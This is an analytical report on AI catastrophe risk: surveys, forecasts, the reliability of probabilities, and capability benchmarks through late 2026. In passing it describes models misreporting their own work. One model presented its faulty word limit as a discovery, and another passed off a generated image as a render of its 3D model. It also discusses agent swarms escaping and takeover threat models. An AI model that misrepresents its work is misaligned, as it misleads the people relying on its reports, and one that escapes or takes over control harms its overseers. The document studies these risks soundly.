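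Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders remove 10% of the agents every day and that each success lets the group add one agent. A lone agent has a 5% chance of success per day, and every 100 agents in the group raise each agent's chance by one percentage point. In a group of 400, each agent has a 9% chance, so the group gains 36 agents a day, loses 40, and shrinks until it dies out. In a group of 600, each agent has an 11% chance, so the group gains 66 a day and loses 60, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger. The threshold is 500 agents, although individual agents are equally capable above and below it.

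If real agents behave like this, safety tests on single agents could miss the danger. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although a model this simple can't show whether a threshold exists or where it lies. To find out, the paper proposes gradually deploying larger groups and measuring how their abilities change with size. Such tests could detect a group that is about to grow out of control while it is still small enough to remove, which neither of RAND's scenario studies was designed to do.

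## Surveys and forecasts: what numbers from experts can show

RAND declined to base its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* on probabilities, but other researchers have asked thousands of people for their estimates. The typical AI researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% or 10%, only about 3% of researchers name it as their main worry, and a large majority want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These results seem to conflict because they come from different questions, and writers on both sides have quoted the answer to one as if it were the answer to another.

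### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted numbers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI. In total, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those they reached.

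Most respondents answered one of three questions about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

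The survey question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is a mistake to quote the result as a 5% chance of extinction. The result is also compatible with RAND's argument that some people would survive almost anything, because survivors could still be permanently disempowered.

The median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI and 5% for one caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, the difference between 5% and 10% in a survey like this means very little.

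Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same.

Non-response is another problem. If the 85% who did not respond to the survey would all have answered zero, the mean on the first question would fall from 16.2% to about 2.4%, and the median to zero. That assumption is extreme, and Grace and colleagues looked for response bias but did not find enough to change the results much. Still, self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the same question.

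Some critics objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that some questions assumed AI able to do every human task will eventually exist. Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained of speculation about extinction with no stated mechanism. Dietterich's objection doesn't account for the numbers in the table, because those three questions don't assume this. Van Erven's is harder to answer, since the respondents may have had very different events in mind.

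People who build AI systems also may not be experts on how those systems could cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Grace and colleagues noticed that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read them.

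### Doubts about current methods

AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of AI research, drew on a survey of 475 people. The Decoder reports that 67% came from academia and 53% from North America. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. Scaling up means building larger systems with more data and computing power.

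Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the survey question as being about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The original wording covered every current approach to AI, so the respondents' doubts were broader than the article suggested.

Brookings made a more serious mistake in July 2025 by using the figure to support its view that superintelligence was far off. The respondents had not given a date. Someone can doubt that today's methods are enough to produce general intelligence and still expect researchers to find better ones within five years. The answer also doesn't show how dangerous the respondents thought general intelligence would be.

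### The 3% who named extinction

In April 2026 Nature reported that 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey ran in June and July 2024, two years before the escapes and resignations of 2026.

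The team thinks asking researchers for probabilities obscures how uncertain and varied their opinions are, so it asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It sorted the 3,718 replies into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. Malicious use was the most common concern, appearing in 10.6% of replies, followed by incorrect use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4%, or roughly 126 replies.

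The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the subject. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Combined, the three would reach up to 8.4%, enough for fourth place. Merging other categories would raise their shares too, so this doesn't show that existential risk is the main concern. But the team would presumably have counted a reply about terrorists using AI to make a virus under malicious use, although it describes one of the main routes to catastrophe.

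The data can't support the conclusion that Karanam, a member of the team, drew in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey question asked only what worried people most, so it can't count those for whom extinction is the second or third biggest worry.

### Why the answers can all be true

If asked what worries them most about their child, few parents would say meningitis. Most would mention school or friends, because problems there are far more common, but they still have the child vaccinated against meningitis.

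Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 90% chance that AI will flood the world with false information. If they all named false information as their top worry, a survey like the London one would record no concern about extinction. Yet they could all still sign the 2023 statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, because a 5% chance of such a catastrophe is an enormous risk.

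In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 68% considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

The 70% figure does not show support for drastic measures. The survey's definition of safety research included making AI systems easier to understand, and one version also mentioned reducing bias. Respondents were split on the pace of AI, with 35% saying they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if progress slowed and 38% if it sped up.

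### Experts and skilled forecasters

AI researchers have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared subject experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast various global risks, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, and those who succeeded were paid.

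The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth of that. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, which is close to the minimum that RAND's Michael Vermeer had in mind. These figures therefore cover a narrower event than the 5% in the 2023 survey, and have an earlier deadline.

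Months of debate changed few minds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore reflect who took part as much as what they knew.

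The institute also surveyed the public, and the results are a reason to be cautious about quoting small probabilities. College graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they answered in odds, with examples of rare events for comparison, than when they answered in percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but even a hundredfold effect would reduce an estimate of 3% to 0.03%.

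By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated it most. This weakens the case for trusting their 0.38% estimate over the experts' 3%. It doesn't show that the experts' estimate is right, because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still misjudge whether it will kill people.

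### 2050 or 2027?

The Forecasting Research Institute also polled its regular AI panel in April and May 2026, and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AI had reached a defined milestone. To meet it, AI had to be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

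The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming that it does happen, their median dates were 2050 and 2047.

That assumption is easy to miss, and the institute's own heading for the result blurs it. An 80% chance of the milestone this century, with half of that chance falling by 2050, is only about a 40% chance by 2050. On the experts' figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The same figures also imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, which is a lot for a government to ignore. (Medians from a group don't multiply exactly, so these are rough numbers.)

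The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They expect this milestone about two decades before the panel expects its own, easier one.

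Part of the gap is due to timing. The November forecast was based mainly on a recent estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The panel had answered months earlier, and its expectations already looked slow. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, METR had already reported a model that could handle tasks of 3.1 hours.

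The AI Futures Project has a mixed record of its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that members of the group moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed, but they revised them sharply less than three months later.

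Frequent revision is reasonable if the evidence has changed. But the estimate concerned only one company, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one it inferred from METR's report. Either something extraordinary has happened or the estimate is too high, and a few more months of data should help show which.

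Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions that ranged from doubt to greater alarm. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to 12 months. His prediction was about takeover, whereas a timeline forecast covers only how soon AI becomes far more capable than people. The forecasts for 2027 have the advantage that they can soon be checked.

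### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think governments should not rely on any of the extinction estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Physics lets astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

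They argue that a good track record doesn't make that judgement more credible, as it normally would. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%. On a broad mix of questions, a standard scoring method would need about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster was worse. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

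This objection goes too far, because someone could test forecasters on rare events alone. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were almost certainly too high. Had they been accurate, the chance of none happening would have been less than 1%. But the rest of the objection still holds, because a good record on bank failures and earthquakes would be weak evidence of skill at predicting human extinction from AI.

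Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors overestimate the risk, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this possibility aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

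Think tank critics of extinction estimates worry about how officials might use them. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost any restriction on AI, even if the 1% was only a guess. The critics don't have this objection to forecasts of benchmark scores or economic effects, because those can be checked against results often enough to show which forecasters are accurate.

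Forecasters reply that words such as "negligible" and "not urgent" are also predictions, only less precise ones. Numbers show how much two people disagree, how much each would change their estimate if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down a power grid, and how estimates shift over time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. News commentators were still contradicting one another that month. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

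One reader of their essay made the better point that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They also have a rough number of their own. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

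People interpret the same number very differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A passenger who heard the same figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave an estimate above 10% in September 2026, much of the public interpreted it as the passenger would.

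These arguments are a good reason not to put any single estimate into a cost-benefit calculation, but a weaker reason to ignore the estimates, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the risk.

### Multiplying premises

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps, or premises, in the catastrophe argument makes a guess easier to examine. If all four are equally likely, the results are:

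- 90% each: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%
- 50% each: 0.5⁴ = 6.25%
- 20% each: 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

The answers for each step differ by a factor of 4.5 at most, but the results differ by a factor of about 400.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give a total that is far too low if people forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of far surpassing people, and gives each of the other three steps a 50% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each of those three steps then has an average chance of 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 1.4%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.5³, or 6.25%.

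The number of steps can also distort the result. If a sceptic splits each of the four premises in two and the reader keeps answering 50% out of habit, the total falls to 0.4% without any new evidence about AI. To be consistent, the reader would have to answer about 71% for each of the eight steps.

The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, and the probabilities of other routes have to be added without counting any outcome twice. In a study reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Adding these to get 24% would be wrong, because an engineered virus could count as both.

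Most people are also unsure how likely each premise is, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates accounted for this and estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates warned that "means are misleading" when the premises are this uncertain.

### Median or mean?

If three forecasters give 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 10%. Almost all of the mean comes from the highest forecast. If that forecaster said 60% instead, the mean would double to about 20% and the median would stay at 1%. In replies to *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers argued over whether a geometric mean would be better. For the original three forecasts, the geometric mean is about 1.4%.

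Whether to use the mean or the median depends on how much the reader trusts each forecaster. If all three seem equally likely to be right, the mean is the best estimate, because there is a one-in-three chance that the risk really is 30%. If the 30% comes from someone who, like the Harvard audience, turned up because they were already worried, the median is safer.

The answers to the 2023 survey are skewed in the same way. The same 1,321 answers give a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a sceptic and a proponent could both quote accurate figures, one about three times the other. The median better describes a typical researcher, but that doesn't make 5% the best estimate of the risk.

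Quoting individual experts leaves even more room for selection. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prominently quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk as "more than 50 percent". Brookings relied on Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero. Both men won the Turing Award for the same line of research, so a reader who sees only one of them quoted could easily mistake his view for that of the field.

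## Measured capabilities: how claims about the pace of progress have held up

Several institutes that called the risk of extinction remote relied on claims about what AI can do, which anyone can check, unlike a probability of extinction, which nobody can check yet. Brookings set out these claims most clearly in July 2025, when it wrote that AI firms were "not very close" to a system that could threaten people. It argued that making models bigger had stopped producing worthwhile gains, that recent progress was confined to subjects with checkable answers, and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Each of these claims can now be compared with seventeen months of results.

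### Did scaling hit a wall?

Brookings wrote that the industry had apparently recognised in 2024 that scaling up training "has hit a wall", with each further increase in data or computing power buying less improvement. Its main example was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had hoped would be good enough to call GPT-5. One of the figures it gave points the other way. GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, so the error rate had fallen by more than a third. (OpenAI's newest reasoning models did worse on this measure than the ones before them.)

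Even if Brookings was right about training, AI can still improve in other ways. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay the commentary summarises, also counted on more efficient algorithms and on techniques that get more out of a finished model, such as letting it reason step by step before it answers. Brookings thought these other improvements would be too small to make up for the limits on training, because the gains from giving models more time to compute an answer had so far been smaller than earlier gains.

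The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good test of that judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, including the months when Brookings saw a wall in AI progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, which Epoch later revised to 169. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The points have no natural meaning, so nobody can say how much useful work 14 of them represent, but a plateau would still show up as flat scores, and the best score has kept rising.

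Brookings also cited Apple researchers who found that models failed completely on hard versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. A model that has to write out every move can fail because of the length alone. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

The ARC-AGI tests mostly avoid this problem by using small puzzles that the model has not seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model into simple game-like environments without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under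 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it.

Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by November. The perfect score came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so the software around a model can matter nearly as much as a new model. Even these lower scores are far above the under 1% recorded eight months earlier.

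None of this proves that bigger training runs kept producing gains. The later gains may have come more from the other routes, in which case Brookings was right about the wall but wrong to think it would hold AI back.

The commentary correctly warns that exponential growth in a finite system can't go on forever, but it doesn't say when the growth will stop. Brookings illustrated exponential growth with someone filling the empty bed of Lake Michigan and doubling the amount of water every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see, after 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. Brookings considered the analogy misleading for AI, but it does show why a nearly dry lakebed is poor evidence that the lake will stay empty.

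### Gains beyond maths and code

According to Brookings, the recent improvements were "limited to science, math, logic, and coding", where the answers are "clear and knowable in advance". This is to be expected because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so it works best where developers can easily and reliably recognise one.

The most spectacular results have been in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version the following month,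 while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a system running on an unreleased Anthropic model took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

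These results are in a field that Brookings named, but they don't fit its explanation, because nobody knew the answers in advance. A computer only needed to be able to check each step of the proof after a model had found it, which is a much weaker requirement than having an answer key. It is also hard to keep calling the gains small.

Freelance work is a better test of whether progress has spread, because most of it has no correct answer. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and audio. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who introduced the index that October, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's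 *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic announced 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

That is roughly four doublings in 13 months, much like the lake. It also supports Brookings' warning about finite systems, because the score can double only once more before it reaches 100%.

The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. For its newer results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The centre also displayed three of Fable 5's projects and wrote that a client would not have accepted any of them as finished. GPT-5.5 was supposed to deliver a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on its own 3D model, but the 3D model was a crude, untextured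 shape, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead.

Operating ordinary software is another skill outside Brookings' list, although a program can often check whether the task was completed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, so the new model is modestly more accurate and much faster.

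The claim that gains were limited to a few technical subjects was reasonably accurate in mid-2025. Gains have since spread to other subjects, although progress is still faster where a machine can check the work.

### The standard for a paid employee

The best evidence for caution comes from Epoch AI, which also compiles the index. Its staff noticed that AI was beating benchmark after benchmark while its effect on the economy grew more slowly, so they tested models on their own jobs. In February 2026 the senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his tasks, and AI failed every one. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a larger attempt that autumn, in which they graded the models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every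 piece of work.

Many of the mistakes were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from.

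Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 17-point gap means that the index does not measure something important about work.

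"None on any task" understates the models' ability for two reasons. Epoch drops a task when models can do it. It had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Pass marks also don't show how close a model came to passing. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it will meet all 20 in only about 2% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would succeed in 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. If real work is anything like this, AI could go from almost never good enough to usually good enough without a sudden jump in ability.

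Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superb at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) had warned against treating brilliance at a few tasks as a prelude to humanlike intelligence. It pointed to self-driving cars, which had absorbed huge investments that had "yet to pay off". That example is now dated, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. The warning itself has held up better, because a model that can prove a theorem may still be unable to run a simple experiment properly.

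### AI doing AI research

Brookings' case for waiting rested mainly on its claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" of agents close to doing AI research, even at a technician's level. That claim no longer holds. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, which few technicians could do. Brookings may have described the evidence of July 2025 fairly, but it concluded that there was "still plenty of time", and the kind of evidence it said was missing was published 13 months later.

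The word "measurable" is an important qualification, however. An agent that gets a score after each attempt can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works. But much of research consists of deciding what to try before there is a score, and AI is still poor at this. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs (60%) about 4% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. They did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse.

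Other tests also found that AI judges overrate AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models until it matched the human judges. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In Epoch's tests, models rated their own work above better work by people.

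Poor judgement limits how far AI can speed up research. Suppose a research team spends three-quarters of its time building and running experiments and one quarter choosing them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the whole process takes 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.325 of the original time, so research goes about three times as fast. Even if building and running experiments took no time, research would go only four times as fast. A larger speedup would require AI with better judgement, or people willing to accept worse decisions.

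*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concluded that nobody had observed "sustained recursive self-improvement" or the other developments that the catastrophe argument requires. A year later, AI is speeding up the work on its own successors. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its historical pace, which suggests that the effect is large, but nobody has demonstrated that AI can keep improving itself without people. The paper's description of AI models as "narrow" has held up less well, since the same few models now do mathematics, office work and animation.

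People at Anthropic seem to think recursive self-improvement is partly under way. Evan Hubinger wrote in September that it was "happening faster than we thought", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the company has warned that recursive self-improvement might be closer than many people believe.

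### Predictions with dates

Proponents have also made predictions that readers can check. The best known are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Brookings quotes an older prediction by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026) cites two by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Claude scores below come from Anthropic.

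| Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed |
| *AI 2027*: agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary software | Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% in November 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that November |
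| *AI 2027*: AI doubles the leading company's rate of algorithmic progress | Late 2026 | METR estimated about twice the historical rate of overall progress at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 at the earliest | Close in mathematics, but not across most professional work |
| Sam Altman: superintelligence within "a few thousand days" | About 2032 | Not yet due |

*AI 2027* predicted benchmark results months too early. Its authors measured progress in 2025 at 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

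The premise that Brookings singled out is harder to grade. The scenario predicted that agents would be "great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025, which is too vague to measure. Its figures for research speed are more useful. It predicted that AI would make the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, twice as fast by the end of the year and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimate is close to the figure for the end of 2026, though the match is rough because METR considered all of Anthropic's progress rather than algorithms alone, and its range was wide. Still, the scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, has held up better on this point than the commentary that dismissed its premise.

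Amodei's prediction comes from a March 2025 filing to the White House, in which Anthropic described powerful AI as matching Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines. Present models come close in mathematics, but one wrongly reported its own faulty word limit as a discovery, an error that a system at that level in most fields would not make. Amodei gave late 2026 only as the earliest date, so he has not been proved wrong. Altman's prediction was even less specific. Counting from September 2024, when he wrote it, 2,000 days end in early 2030 and 5,000 in mid-2038.

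Amodei warned that a swarm could take over the internet, with the date falling between March and September 2027. Franzen was among those who doubted the warning. Because Amodei said only that this could happen, a year without such a takeover would make his warning look less plausible but would not refute it.

Sceptics have mostly avoided dates, which makes their record look better than it is. Yann LeCun's forecast that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" will be hard to prove wrong for a long time. Brookings also quotes his claim, made with Jacob Browning, that a system trained on language alone will "never approximate human intelligence". Today's leading models can't be used to test this claim, because their developers also train them on images and on the results of the models' own actions. This broader training may even support LeCun's view, since he wanted AI to learn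 from more than words, but it weakens his argument as a reason to expect slow progress.

### Have the institutes changed their minds?

Brookings returned to the subject twice in September 2026, with a joint reply by its scholars, *Is the AI existential threat real*, and a podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, on whether fears about human existence were overshadowing immediate threats. The July 2025 commentary had raised the same concern. The subject had clearly become more pressing, but Brookings takes no institutional position, so a new publication doesn't withdraw an old one. The 2025 commentary, which says that superintelligence "seems remote", is still available.

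Some analysts are concerned about AI for reasons that don't depend on superintelligence. One is Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). In CFR's June 2026 interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he rejected the idea that the first company to build a model able to write its own successor will win everything. He expected adoption to be slowed by shortages of data centres and electricity, and by arguments over liability, customers' data and office politics. Yet he thought Anthropic's Mythos model could already make the whole internet unstable in the wrong hands, and he wanted compulsory government tests before companies release such models.

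Mallaby's position is more robust than the one Brookings took in 2025, which weakens with every jump in benchmark scores, because he can be right about slow adoption and still want immediate action. Offices may take years to adopt a new model, but his argument about friction is weaker for criminals, who don't need a legal department's approval to use one.

In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute in Washington, urged American and Chinese officials to seriously discuss in their coming talks the possibility that people could lose control of the most advanced models. Three years earlier, mainstream institutes mostly discussed that possibility as something campaigners had raised.

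### What greater ability leaves open

These results bear mainly on the first premise of the catastrophe argument, that AI becomes far more capable than people. If the probabilities of the other three steps stay the same, a reader's overall estimate of the risk rises in proportion to the probability they give this premise. Becoming certain of it would double the overall estimate of a reader who had given it a 50% chance, and multiply by 20 the estimate of one who had given it 5%. The evidence should therefore have the largest effect on people who accepted the rest of the argument but dismissed the danger as remote, as Brookings did.

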